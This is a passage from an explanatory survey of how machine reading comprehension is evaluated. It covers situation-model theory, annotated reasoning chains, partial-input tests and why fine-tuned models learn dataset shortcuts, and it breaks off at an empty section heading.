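The template's four groups come from psychological research on the situation model, which is a reader's coherent representation of what a text describes. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) recounts a 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks. People heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath "them". Later, many thought they had heard "it", meaning the log. People who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely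 made this mistake. The two wordings describe the same scene only when the turtles are on the log, so people had apparently remembered the scene more than the words.

The psychologist Walter Kintsch built this idea into his construction-integration model, an influential theory of how people understand text. It has three levels:

- The surface level consists of the exact words and their grammar.
- The textbase consists of the ideas that the text expresses and the connections between them.
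- The situation model is the state of affairs that the text describes, which the reader builds by combining the text with existing knowledge.

The theory is named after its two stages, construction and integration. During construction, crude rules produce many candidate ideas, including wrong ones. For a sentence about a gunman robbing a bank, they produce both meanings of "bank", the financial institution and the side of a river. During integration, ideas that fit together strengthen one another and isolated ones fade. The financial meaning remains because it is linked to the money and the gunman.

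Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, calculate the second stage by repeating one operation:

new a = C·a / (sum of the entries of C·a)

Here a gives the activation of each idea or word, and C gives the strength of the link between every pair. The researchers applied this to two sentences about Nick, who decides to go to the movies and looks in the newspaper to see what is playing. The calculation had 38 elements, and their values settled after seven rounds. A test sentence's familiarity is the sum of the activations of its elements. "He looked at the newspaper", which comes from the text, scores 0.347. The plausible inference "Nick wanted to see a film" scores 0.256, and "Nick went swimming" scores 0.153. The researchers set the link strengths by trial and error to match human data, so the match only modestly supports the theory.

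The human data are better evidence that the levels differ. Susan Zimny, one of the paper's co-authors, had people read short texts about familiar routines and then judge whether they had seen various test sentences, either immediately or after 40 minutes, two days or four days. People remember the wording if they recognise an original sentence more readily than a paraphrase. They remember what the text stated if they accept a paraphrase more readily than an inference, and they remember the situation if they accept an inference more readily than a new sentence that merely suits the topic. Memory for wording appeared only in the immediate test. Memory for what the text stated faded over the four days but did not vanish, while memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues caution that rates of forgetting depend on the material and the task.

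A reader can also have a good textbase and a poor situation model. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson describe someone reading about the valves of the heart without recalling how its chambers are arranged. This reader might repeat the text by rote and say correctly that it was about valves, but could not work out how the heart functions.

Sugawara and colleagues apply the three levels to machine reading. In their example, a princess climbs out of a tower window while her mother is asleep, wanders a good way and finally goes into a forest. They write one question for each level:

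| Level | Question | Answer | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Who climbed out of the castle? | The princess | The subject of the first event |
| Textbase | Where did the princess wander after escaping? | The forest | Who "she" is, and that climbing out was an escape |
| Situation model | What would happen if her mother was not sleeping? | Someone would soon catch the princess | The ability to imagine a different course of events |

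The questions are aimed at these levels, but a model may not need to reach them to answer correctly. Sugawara and colleagues point out that a reader might answer the second question just by looking for a place. They also put multi-hop reasoning at the textbase level, because combining two facts doesn't require a coherent picture of the whole text. A high score on HotpotQA would therefore be weak evidence that a model grasps the situation a text describes.

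The template mostly covers the situation model. One theory behind it, the event-indexing model, has five dimensions: time, space, entity, causation and motivation (*Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*). Dunietz and colleagues have no separate group for entities because they expect that answering the other questions will require knowing who did what to whom.

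### How language models score

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SCOP*, test language models on comprehension tasks that range from single sentences to whole documents. They used 4,682 items from 12 datasets. The averages below are for four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Level | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Identify the one sentence that supports an answer | 93.55% |
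| Inferring | Identify all the sentences that an answer needs | 37.38% |
| Interpreting | Put missing sentences back, place subheadings, or pick out the key sentences | 31.02% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models understand local information better than global information. This is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. Only an exact match counts, so a model that finds both necessary sentences and adds a third gets no credit. For research papers, the "key sentences" were those in the introduction that most resembled the sentences of the abstract, and a careful reader could reasonably choose others. Three people who checked a sample of the items unanimously accepted only 81 per cent as valid. The main results also cover only models, so they don't show how a competent person would score.

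The same study measured how often a model gave the right answer but named the wrong supporting sentences. This happened on 2 to 5 per cent of locating questions and 13 to 23 per cent of inferring questions. Some of these cases must be harmless, such as when the model named one unnecessary sentence. Also, the sentences a model names may not be the ones it used.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a language model told to imitate a child learning to read still easily combined information from the whole text. This suggests that SCOP's low scores for global understanding partly reflect its unusual tasks and strict marking.

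Stories with a contradiction test the situation model more directly. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of stories that were identical except for one passage. In one incoherent version, Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. Earlier experiments had found that people notice such conflicts as they read. Six open models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, rated coherent stories an average of 1.66 points higher than incoherent ones, and the gap was less than a point for four of the six. The models' internal states distinguished the stories better than their ratings did.

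The models were also more sensitive to events that clashed with a setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than to behaviour that clashed with a character's traits. Human readers show no such difference. General knowledge about restaurants is enough to notice that the jeans are out of place, while noticing that Mary's cheeseburger is out of character requires remembering what the story said about her. The models may therefore have relied on general knowledge more than on the story. The models tested were fairly small or dated from 2024, so stronger ones may do better.

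Newer models still have trouble with motives. *MultivationBench* (2026) contains questions about why characters act as they do in stories that combine text with other media. Models, including Gemini 3 Flash, averaged between 8.65 and 38.51 per cent exact match per story, which requires answering every question about a story correctly. A model can score low on this measure while answering most questions correctly. One that gets 90 per cent of unrelated questions right will get ten in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time. Dunietz and colleagues' question groups avoid most of this problem because they are small and each concerns a single piece of information.

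### Where the list runs out

An evaluator who writes a record of understanding must decide how much detail to include. Dunietz and colleagues had five annotators try out their guidelines on 12 stories. The annotators generally agreed on what happened and in what order, but not on which unstated events to include. They gave similar causes and motives, though they divided the causal chains differently and sometimes compared an action with different alternatives. Sketching each scene first helped them agree on where things were.

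For the remaining differences, the researchers suggest the pyramid method, which comes from research on summarisation. Someone merges the records into one list of facts and weights each fact by the number of annotators who mentioned it. If all five wrote that it was raining and two wrote that Rover dislikes getting wet, the facts would have weights of 5 and 2, and a model that expressed only the first would earn 5 points out of 7. However, annotators sometimes left out facts because they were self-evident, so the method can give obvious facts low weights, even though Dunietz and colleagues wanted to test them precisely because question writers overlook them.

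Some disagreements have no correct resolution. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) lists fifty tasks involved in understanding a narrative and classifies them by how much room they leave for interpretation. It treats locations and the order of events as having a single right answer, and causes and characters' motives as having a range of defensible answers that depends on the reader's perspective. Causes and motives make up half of the template's groups and most of the questions in the XLNet experiment.

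Their list also includes suspense, the narrator's point of view, the moral and the author's intent, all of which the template omits. Dunietz and colleagues present the template as a minimum, so a model that did well on it could still miss the point of a story.

Other kinds of text need different lists. Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments*, contrast stories, which follow characters and their actions through time, with expository texts, which develop ideas about a topic through their logical connections. Questions about motives are of little use for the text on heart valves, whose template would have to cover the layout of the chambers and the direction of blood flow. Even for stories, it can be hard to predict what readers will construct. Zimny wrote her texts about routines such as going to the movies because psychologists had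 already established what people expect in them. Kintsch and colleagues admit that for most texts they had no clear idea what situation model a reader would form.

Even a perfect list would be open to Ray Choudhury and colleagues' objection that extracting the right facts does not show a sound process. A model could answer that Rover ran inside to stay dry by relying on what dogs usually do, without using the sentence about the rain. The chain in Rover's case explains why Rover went inside, but it does not specify which sentences a reader should use to work that out, or in what order.

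## Specifying the steps from text to answer

A record of understanding lists what a reader should know after reading a text, but not how the reader learns it. An evaluator can add this by naming the operations that lead from the passage to the answer, such as identifying who "He" refers to or comparing two dates. Some researchers label each question with the skills it requires. Others write out the steps for each question, which takes more work but gives an evaluator more to check.

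### Skill labels

*Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Kido and colleagues, 2017) lists 13 skills a reader may need, including coreference resolution, mathematical reasoning and understanding cause and effect. One example comes from MCTest, a set of children's stories. Sara wants to play on a baseball team but has never tried to hit a ball. Her dad gives her a bat, and "together they went to the park to practice". The question is why Sara was practising, and the answer is that she wanted to play on a team. To answer it, a reader has to connect her wish with the trip to the park, recognise that "they" means Sara and her dad, and understand that "team" is short for "baseball team".

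Four people labelled 100 questions from each of six datasets in this way, and their agreement on a sample of 62 questions was 90.1 per cent. Such labels are useful for comparing datasets. Coreference resolution was needed for 49 per cent of the MCTest questions, compared with 13 per cent of the SQuAD questions. SQuAD's encyclopedia paragraphs are much harder to read than MCTest's stories, yet its questions needed slightly fewer skills on average (1.28, compared with 1.56).

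The labels are less useful for judging an answer. "Coreference" applies to the question about Sara and to the one about Leo Strauss, but doesn't identify which words a model should connect in either passage. The annotators also saw the correct answer before they chose the labels, so they described how to confirm an answer, not how to find one. Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure how well a system searches a passage for the sentences it needs.

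A label can also correctly describe the steps a question calls for even when a model can answer without them. *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from HotpotQA that asks for the 2010 population of a city 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. One text places the station 2.1 miles northeast of Smyrna, Georgia, and another gives Smyrna's population. The question seems to require a reader to reverse the direction, identify the city and look up its population. A model could skip these steps by searching for "2010", which appears in only one sentence of the supplied texts, the one containing the answer.

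*QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of more than 200 datasets, draws the general conclusion that no question requires a skill by itself. Whether a model needs the skill depends on the rest of the dataset too, because the other questions may teach it a cue that works just as well. The survey sorts skills into five groups:

- Inference: drawing a conclusion from what the text and question state.
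- Retrieval: knowing whether there is an answer and where to look for it.
- Interpreting and manipulating the input: understanding its words and numbers, including coreference and arithmetic.
- World modelling: keeping track of places, times, causes and what each character knows.
- Multi-step reasoning: chaining any of the above.

The survey treats the groups as independent dimensions, so one question can belong to several. For example, if a text says that John wears white and Mary wears black, answering "Who wears darker clothes?" requires understanding the word "darker" and drawing an inference, because the text does not state the answer.

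*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2019) makes skill labels testable by pairing each of 12 skills with something to remove from the input. If a model still answers a question correctly after the pronouns are removed, the question did not require it to resolve pronouns. This gives "required" a definite meaning but narrows the skills. Reasoning about causes, for instance, becomes the use of explicit words such as "because" and "therefore". The lines about Sara contain no such words, so this test would miss the causal reasoning in her story.

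### Three steps, worked through

Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote out steps for two narrow skills, comparison and coreference. They assume that a person reads the question first, then looks for the answer in the passage. The person interprets the question, finds the relevant information by matching expressions in the question with expressions in the passage that refer to the same things, and performs the operation the question requires.

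The comparison example is the question "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?" The passage describes *Blind Shaft* as a 2003 film and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* as a 1932 film. For coreference, the passage is "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii", and the question is who was born in Hawaii.

| Step | Film question | Obama question |
|---|---|---|
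| Interpret the question | "Came out" links a film to a release date. There are two films, and "earlier" asks for the one with the smaller date. | "Born" links a person to a place. The place is Hawaii and the person is unknown. |
| Find the information | Match each title to the same title in the passage, and "came out" to the year given for each film: *Blind Shaft*, 2003; *The Mask of Fu Manchu*, 1932. | Match "Hawaii" to "Hawaii" in the passage, which gives the pair "He", Hawaii. |
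| Perform the operation | min(2003, 1932) = 1932, so the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. | "He" is Barack Obama, so the answer is Barack Obama. |

The Strauss question would need a longer version, because the reader has to find out who wrote the book before looking for a birthplace. Ray Choudhury and colleagues say their scheme could be extended to more complex cases.

The steps let researchers predict what should change the answer. If "later" replaces "earlier", the answer should become *Blind Shaft*. The researchers also use the steps to define two groups of words for each question, those that should matter more and those that should matter less. In the film question, the word that expresses the comparison should matter more than incidental words such as "which" and "or". In the Obama passage, "Barack Obama" and "He" should matter more than words such as "44th" and "president".

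The researchers leave some words out of both groups. For coreference, they leave out passage words that also appear in the question, such as "born" and "Hawaii", which is sensible because a model that only matches words would use them too. For comparison, they leave out the titles and the verbs.

These predictions cover only the final step. Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue that a model cannot perform that step properly without interpreting the question, and that matching names between the question and the passage was mostly trivial in their data because the spelling is usually the same. The first argument works better for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gives the wrong film may have compared the dates wrongly or attached a date to the wrong film, and a test of the final step won't show which.

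### What annotators write down

Ray Choudhury and colleagues specified reasoning for whole classes of question. Other researchers have asked people to write down the reasoning for individual questions, and what those people record determines what an evaluator can check.

The simplest record of the steps is a list of sentences. For *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), crowdworkers read two Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote a question about both, and marked the sentences needed to answer it, called supporting facts. One question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone musician who died shortly before the band's album *Apple* came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the worker marked five of the paragraphs' eight sentences.

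Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, object that sentences are too coarse a unit. The first sentence marked for that question states that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and also that Malfunkshun is a rock band. Only the second fact bears on the question, but a model that picks out the sentence gets full credit whichever fact it used. They therefore had workers write derivations, in which each step is a short statement linking two things. Another HotpotQA question asks where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. The two formats look like this:

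| | Supporting facts | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| From the article on the film | The whole sentence naming its writer, director and producer | Big Stone Gap / is directed by / Adriana Trigiani |
| From the article on Trigiani | The whole sentence listing her occupations and where she is based | Adriana Trigiani / is from / Greenwich Village, New York City |

The derivation shows how the facts connect, since one step ends with Trigiani and the next begins with her. But it wrongly says that she is from Greenwich Village, when the article says only that she is based there. Two experts checked 50 derivation steps and judged that 48 followed from their source sentences, so most workers were careful. Still, mistakes in the written steps can distort the scores of models judged against them.

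Derivations also leave out the operation that combines the facts. For the question of whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the recorded steps are that Derrickson is an American director and Wood was an American filmmaker. Neither step compares their nationalities, so a model could produce both steps and still answer "no".

2WikiMultiHopQA, the benchmark that supplied the film question, partly fills this gap. *ConRAG* (2026), which tests a multi-hop question-answering system on it, explains that some of the benchmark's questions depend on one of 28 logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather.

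*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) defines a three-part explanation and applies it to Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. For the query "how many seats in university of michigan stadium", the annotator selects a sentence that implies the answer, "Its official capacity is 107,601", and then marks "Its" and "university of michigan stadium" as referring to the same thing. Software replaces both with X, which leaves the pattern that if X's official capacity is some number, that number answers "how many seats in X".

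This format records the matching of references more precisely than a derivation does, but it allows only one answer sentence. Of the questions with a valid answer in the passage, 77 per cent fitted the format. The film question would not fit, because the two dates are in different sentences. When the three annotators, all co-authors of the paper, sorted 100 examples into those that fitted, those that didn't and those with no valid answer, they agreed on average only 73.9 per cent of the time. One of them had applied the single-sentence rule more strictly than the others.

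For questions that need arithmetic, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *R3*, recorded the operations themselves. They annotated more than 60,000 questions from DROP, including one that asks how many field goals over 40 yards a match report mentions:

- Parse the problem: count(filter(over 40 yards, field goals)).
- Retrieve the information: the field goals were from 48, 29 and 41 yards.
- Derive the answer: the filter keeps 48 and 41, and counting them gives 2.

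This is close to the scheme for the film question, but with filtering and counting instead of comparison. To keep the records uniform, annotators could choose operations only from a fixed list and fill them in only with words from the question. Software then drafted the last part for them to correct.

In all these formats, people explain a question that already exists. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, worked in the opposite direction and built long questions out of short ones. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" comes from three:

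1. At what location did Billy Giles die? Belfast.
2. What part of the UK is Belfast located in? Northern Ireland.
3. What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland? Pound sterling.

Each answer becomes part of the next question, and the dataset's roughly 25,000 questions have two to four such steps. In some, two separate answers feed into a later question. To make sure the steps depended on each other, the researchers hid the earlier answer from a trained model and discarded pairs of questions where the model could still answer the later question.

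Unlike supporting facts, the chain gives an evaluator an expected answer at every step. However, *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) points out that MuSiQue identifies the relevant paragraphs but not the relevant sentences.

Researchers still use these chains, though not always to check reasoning. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses them to produce training material. It then tests its models on the full questions without the chain and scores only the final answer.

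### Why the steps are hard to pin down

Readers can often reach the correct answer from the same passage by different valid steps. "Pre-Code" is a term for Hollywood films made before the industry began to enforce its censorship code strictly in 1934. A reader who knows this can tell that *The Mask of Fu Manchu* came out before 2003 without using the year 1932. Similarly, someone who knows that Belfast is in the United Kingdom can answer "pound sterling" without thinking about Northern Ireland. Both readers would fail a test that required the written steps, although their reasoning is valid.

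Evaluators also have to decide how detailed the steps should be, including which obvious facts to state. Inoue and colleagues gave their workers the example of finding the birthday of Barack Obama's wife. They rejected a derivation that gave only Michelle Obama's date of birth because it did not state that she was his wife, which they explained was obvious to people but not to an AI.

A step that is too coarse can hide a mistake. The pattern for Michigan Stadium treats capacity as the number of seats. One of Inoue and colleagues' questions asks how many people can sit in an ice hockey arena in Maine, which has a capacity of 4,000 but only 3,677 seats. The stadium pattern would give the wrong answer, 4,000. A model could match the expected explanation for Michigan and still rely on an assumption that fails elsewhere. Splitting the step in two would expose the assumption, but each added step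 is another place where a sound method may differ from the written one.

Written steps may also suit the person who wrote them better than the system that has to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues' annotators, like those who assigned the 13 skills, had the correct answer in front of them, so their records leave out the search for it and the candidates a solver would have to rule out. A model may not follow the steps in order either. People may read the question before the passage, but a model such as BERT processes both together as a single input. An evaluator can reasonably require the model's answer to depend on the word "earlier" and on both dates, but has little reason to require the model to process them one after another.

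Questions that depend on common sense are harder still to divide into steps. Schlegel and colleagues have a separate category for "intuitive" knowledge, which is hard to state as a set of facts. Their example is knowing that numbers in brackets after a name in a biography usually give the person's dates of birth and death. Sara's story has the same difficulty. An annotator could write that practice makes people better at baseball, that teams prefer better players, and that Sara knew both of these things, but it is not clear where the list should stop.

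Even a complete chain would not prove the answer, since Sara might have gone to the park mainly to please her dad. *QA Dataset Explosion* similarly distinguishes between questions whose answers follow strictly from the text and questions whose answers the text only makes likely.

A fixed list of operations can hide this problem. One of Wang and colleagues' questions asks what event finalised the transfer of the Lordship of Dernbach to Nassau. The recorded operation is "span", applied to the words "finalized the Lordship of Dernbach being transferred to nassau". This amounts to saying "find the answer in the passage". The annotation follows the rules, but it gives an evaluator nothing to test beyond the answer.

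### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to accept several derivations. Inoue and colleagues collected three for each of 4,588 questions and scored a model's derivation against whichever one it matched best. The score pairs up the steps and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, based on spelling. In one of their illustrations, a model writes three steps, the reference has five, and the three pairs score 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8:

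- The total is 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3 = 0.63.
- Recall is 1.9/5 = 0.38.
- F1 is 2 × 1.9/(3 + 5) = 0.475.

To find out what a good score would be, the researchers had qualified workers write new derivations for 100 questions. These earned an average F1 of 69.0 out of 100 against one reference, 73.2 against two and 75.6 against three. Even with three references, the workers lost about a quarter of the marks, much of it over wording, because "is in", "is a town in" and "is located in" count as different relations. A model could therefore score low because it reasoned badly or only because it used an unusual phrase.

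The workers received 30 cents per derivation, so three references cost 90 cents a question before any checking. Only 45 of the 256 people who took the qualifying test passed it. Even with more references, a valid derivation that none of the workers thought of would still be missing.

Another remedy is to write questions that can be answered by only one route, as Trivedi and colleagues tried to do. This produces some questions that hardly anyone would ask, such as one about the number of Germans in a "colonial holding in Aruba's continent" that the reader must identify by the country that once governed it. Filtering with a model also removes only the alternative routes that the model can find. Strict formats such as QED avoid some disputes by excluding awkward questions, but the results apply only to the questions that remain.

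Evaluators can also specify only the information that any valid route must use, rather than the full chain. Ray Choudhury and colleagues essentially do this when they test whether the comparison word matters. This approach takes little work, because one rule covers thousands of questions, and it does not penalise a model for working in an unfamiliar way.

The drawback is that a bad method may meet the requirement. Suppose a model responds to "earlier" by choosing the second film named in the question and to "later" by choosing the first. It would answer both versions of the film question correctly, and its answers would depend on the comparison word, but it would do so without using either date. Requiring the answer to depend on both dates as well would rule this model out. For that requirement to be fair, the evaluator would first have to delete "pre-Code" from the passage, because a reader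 who knows the term could answer without the year 1932.

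## Removing what the answer should depend on

If the answer to the film question should depend on both release dates, an evaluator can delete one date and ask the question again. A model that needs the date should now do no better than guessing. A guess between two films is right half the time, so the evaluator needs to test many questions. A model that still scores 90 per cent over a few hundred of them must be using something other than the deleted dates.

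In a partial-input test, the evaluator withholds something the expected reasoning requires, such as a fact, the whole passage or the order of the words, and counts how many questions the model can still answer. The test takes little effort and needs no access to the model's internals. It also works on people, and psychologists used it on students long before anyone tried it on neural networks.

### What a score is evidence of

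The reason for running such tests comes from psychology. The psychologist Samuel Messick divided construct validity, or whether a test measures what it should, into six aspects. Sugawara and colleagues apply them to machine reading in their paper on test design:

| Aspect | What an evaluator of a reading test checks |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the questions cover the range of skills that reading involves |
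| Substantive | Whether answering correctly requires the intended process |
| Structural | Whether the scoring reflects the parts of the ability, for instance with separate marks for intermediate steps |
| Generalisability | Whether the scores are reliable and carry over to other datasets and models |
| External | Whether the scores relate to scores on other tests as one would expect |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the scores, for instance if the model is biased or easy to attack |

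They consider the substantive aspect the most important for reading because so many of a reader's steps are hidden. They found that most datasets gave evaluators no way to verify that a model had used the intended skill. A partial-input test addresses this problem. If a model can answer a question without the passage, a correct answer to that question is not evidence of reading.

Evidence about the other aspects can't replace this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied the external aspect by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks labelled as testing different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did, although those with the same label should agree more. One general ability may drive most of the scores, and the researchers did not correct for that possibility.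 Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

The study offers little evidence about reading in particular. Its comprehension group had three members. The researchers dropped BoolQ because the models' scores were too close together, and one of the remaining two is a set of text classification tasks. A more basic limit is that two reading tests would rank the models very similarly if every model used the same shortcut on both.

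### Students without the passage

The SAT, an American college entrance test, includes multiple-choice questions about short passages. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, gave undergraduates the questions without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those who did well tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. The researchers concluded that the task largely measured things other than reading comprehension.

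The test's designers were revising it at the time. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, accepted that people can answer some questions without the passage even on carefully made tests, and gave the revised version without its passages to 350 high school students. Education Week (1994) reports that these students scored above chance but below 10,000 others who had taken the test with its passages. The gap reached 21 percentage points on some questions. A separate study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, judged more than 60 per cent of the revised test's questions flawed.

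Researchers disagreed about what above-chance scores without the passages showed. Freedle and Kostin (1996), who had already published a defence of the test, reanalysed the critical studies in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* and examined how other questions on the same passage affect a test taker's guesses. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the critics' reply to the earlier defence, argued that the above-chance scores mattered less than the high correlation between performance with and without the passages.

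That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A student with a large vocabulary and wide general knowledge will probably both guess well and read well, so the two scores would rise together even if everyone who had the passage used it. The 21-point gap suggests that many students did use it, at least on some questions. Both sides could be partly right, since the questions allowed good guessing and students still gained from reading the passage.

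The SAT results also provide a standard for judging machines. A model that beats chance without the passage may be doing only what a competent person could do, so the questions may be at fault.

### Models given part of the input

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, brought the method to machine reading. They tested models on five benchmarks, giving them only the question or only the passage. On 14 of the 20 artificial tasks in bAbI, a model that never saw the question got more than half the answers right, and it sometimes matched a model with the full input. The Children's Book Test supplies 20 sentences of a story, but models did about as well with only the last one. Withholding the question or the passage hurt performance more on SQuAD and on a benchmark built from CNN news articles.

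Evaluators can't always remove the passage, because some models cannot process an empty one. *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (2021) therefore paired questions with irrelevant passages. When the passage came from another question chosen at random, a model called GenBERT still made the same prediction for more than 56 per cent of questions. It did so far less often when the substitute contained no numbers. Because the choice of substitute can change the result considerably, evaluators should try more than one.

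For multiple-choice tests, the evaluator also has to allow for chance. One way is to work out how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives without the passage:

share kept = (score without passage − chance) / (full score − chance)

In their study of 12 reading skills, Sugawara and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of BERT on each benchmark and then tested it with every word of the passage removed. Their scores give these shares for three benchmarks:

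| Benchmark | Full input | No passage | Chance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 87.8% | 32.5% | 25% | 12% |
| RACE | 68.8% | 41.0% | 25% | 37% |
| MultiRC | 78.0% | 61.7% | 50% | 42% |

When the researchers gave the model MCTest's stories and answer options without the questions, it still chose the right option 61.6 per cent of the time, presumably because the right option often fits the story better than the wrong ones do. MCTest had looked sound when they removed the stories instead, so an evaluator has to withhold each part of the input in turn.

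Most of the study concerned smaller changes, each matched to a skill, which the researchers made to ten datasets. The table gives the average change relative to the original score, along with the F1 on SQuAD, which was 91.5 before any changes:

| Change to the text | Average change in score | F1 on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Drop causal words such as "because" | −0.4% | 91.2 |
| Drop pronouns | −0.9% | 91.2 |
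| Shuffle the order of the sentences | −4.6% | 90.3 |
| Keep only content words | −10.8% | 80.7 |
| Shuffle the words within each sentence | −21.5% | 62.1 |
| Keep only the sentences most like the question | −30.4% | 68.5 |
| Replace every word with a code | −52.6% | 61.2 |

The last and most drastic change replaced each word with a label such as "noun27", using the same label wherever the word appeared in the passage or question. A model trained on these labels had no access to word meanings, yet it scored 61.2 F1 on SQuAD by matching labels in the question to labels in the passage. This worked much less well on HotpotQA, where the score fell from 63.6 to 16.8, mostly because of the distracting paragraphs. Without those paragraphs, the model scored 56.4 with words replaced by labels.

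Dropping pronouns had little effect, which shows that hardly any of the questions BERT answered correctly depended on them. Without "He", the Strauss passage still has "was born in Germany" after a sentence about Strauss, so any reader would still know who was born there. Neither BERT's high score on these questions nor the small effect of dropping pronouns shows whether it could resolve them.

The researchers also checked by hand 40 questions that BERT had answered correctly on the original text, 20 of them from RACE. When they shuffled every word in the RACE passages, the model still got 75 per cent of the questions right, but people found only 30 per cent solvable. The shuffled passage for one question, about a teacher called Chris Ulmer, was gibberish, yet the model still chose "He praises his students one by one". The comparison slightly favours the model, because it got credit for lucky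 guesses while people had to find a reason for the answer in the text. However, guessing among four options would give only about 25 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model had picked up regularities in the options, and in their relation to the passage, that people do not notice.

### One paragraph where two should be needed

Multi-hop questions allow a more specific test because their designers specify what a model has to combine. Sugawara and colleagues cite two 2019 studies that found models answered such questions from a single paragraph: *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, by Min, Wallace and colleagues, and *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, by Chen and Durrett. Min and colleagues built a model that read each HotpotQA paragraph separately, so it could not combine information from different paragraphs. It scored 67 F1,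 about the same as the multi-hop systems of the time.

For example, a model may be asked where in New York the director of *Big Stone Gap* is based. If only one of the ten paragraphs mentions a New York neighbourhood, the model can answer "Greenwich Village" without finding out who directed the film.

Asking the model to mark its supporting facts may not expose this. The model could mark the sentence about the film because it contains the title, and the sentence about Adriana Trigiani because it contains the answer. It would then get a full score without using the fact that connects the two sentences, that Trigiani directed the film. Trivedi and colleagues, who later built MuSiQue, called this disconnected reasoning in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020).

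They tested for it as follows:

1. Remove the first supporting fact, and record the model's answer and the facts it marks.
2. Put it back, remove the second, and record the same things.
3. Merge the two sets of results with a simple rule that cannot connect one fact to the other.

If a model sees each fact separately and its merged outputs give the correct answer, it could have answered correctly without seeing both facts together. XLNet scored 72 F1 for its answers on HotpotQA, but only 18 of those points required the facts to be together. A much simpler, older network scored about the same on that part, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from points that didn't require seeing the facts together.

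Disconnected reasoning accounts for at most the other 54 points, because a model that could have found "Greenwich Village" from one paragraph may still have traced the director when it had both. Their later filter for MuSiQue, which hid earlier answers from a model, applies the same idea while the dataset is being built. That is a better time to use it, because when a question can't be answered from one paragraph, there is less doubt about how a model reached its answer.

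### Why models learn the shortcut first

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* that fine-tuned models tend to use available shortcuts, which makes the presence of those shortcuts matter more.

Researchers built pairs of questions from SQuAD that differed in whether a shortcut was available. In one pair, the question is when Luther graduated. The harder version's passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, so a model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The easier version omits the sentence with the 1501 date, so a model can answer correctly by looking for the only date left. In a second set of pairs, the easier passage repeated the question's wording and the harder one paraphrased it.

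The researchers then trained models on mixtures of the two versions. BiDAF, a neural network older than BERT, scored 69 F1 on the harder questions after training only on harder ones. When 90 per cent of its training questions had a shortcut, it scored 55. BERT scored higher overall, but its score fell in the same way.

Two further measurements suggest why. BERT needed 250 training steps to reach 90 F1 on the easier version of its training questions and 350 on the harder version. When the researchers blocked parts of its final layer, BERT could reach 91 F1 on the easier questions with 96 unblocked units, but needed 384 for the harder ones.

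Training adjusts a network in whatever direction reduces its errors fastest, which at first means learning the shortcut. If the shortcut works for nine questions in ten, the network then makes few errors from which it could learn anything better. When only 10 per cent of the training questions had shortcuts, the gap between BiDAF's scores on the two versions was at one stage 27 points, but it later narrowed to 24 as the model improved on the harder questions. When 90 per cent had shortcuts, its score on the harder questions hardly changed after the first few hundred steps.

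In a sample that Lai and colleagues checked by hand, 6 of the 36 answerable harder questions did not require paraphrasing. This probably makes the two versions of each question look too similar, so the real difference may be larger. The experiment covers only two kinds of shortcut, and only models that learn from a benchmark's own training questions.

### What a language model already knows

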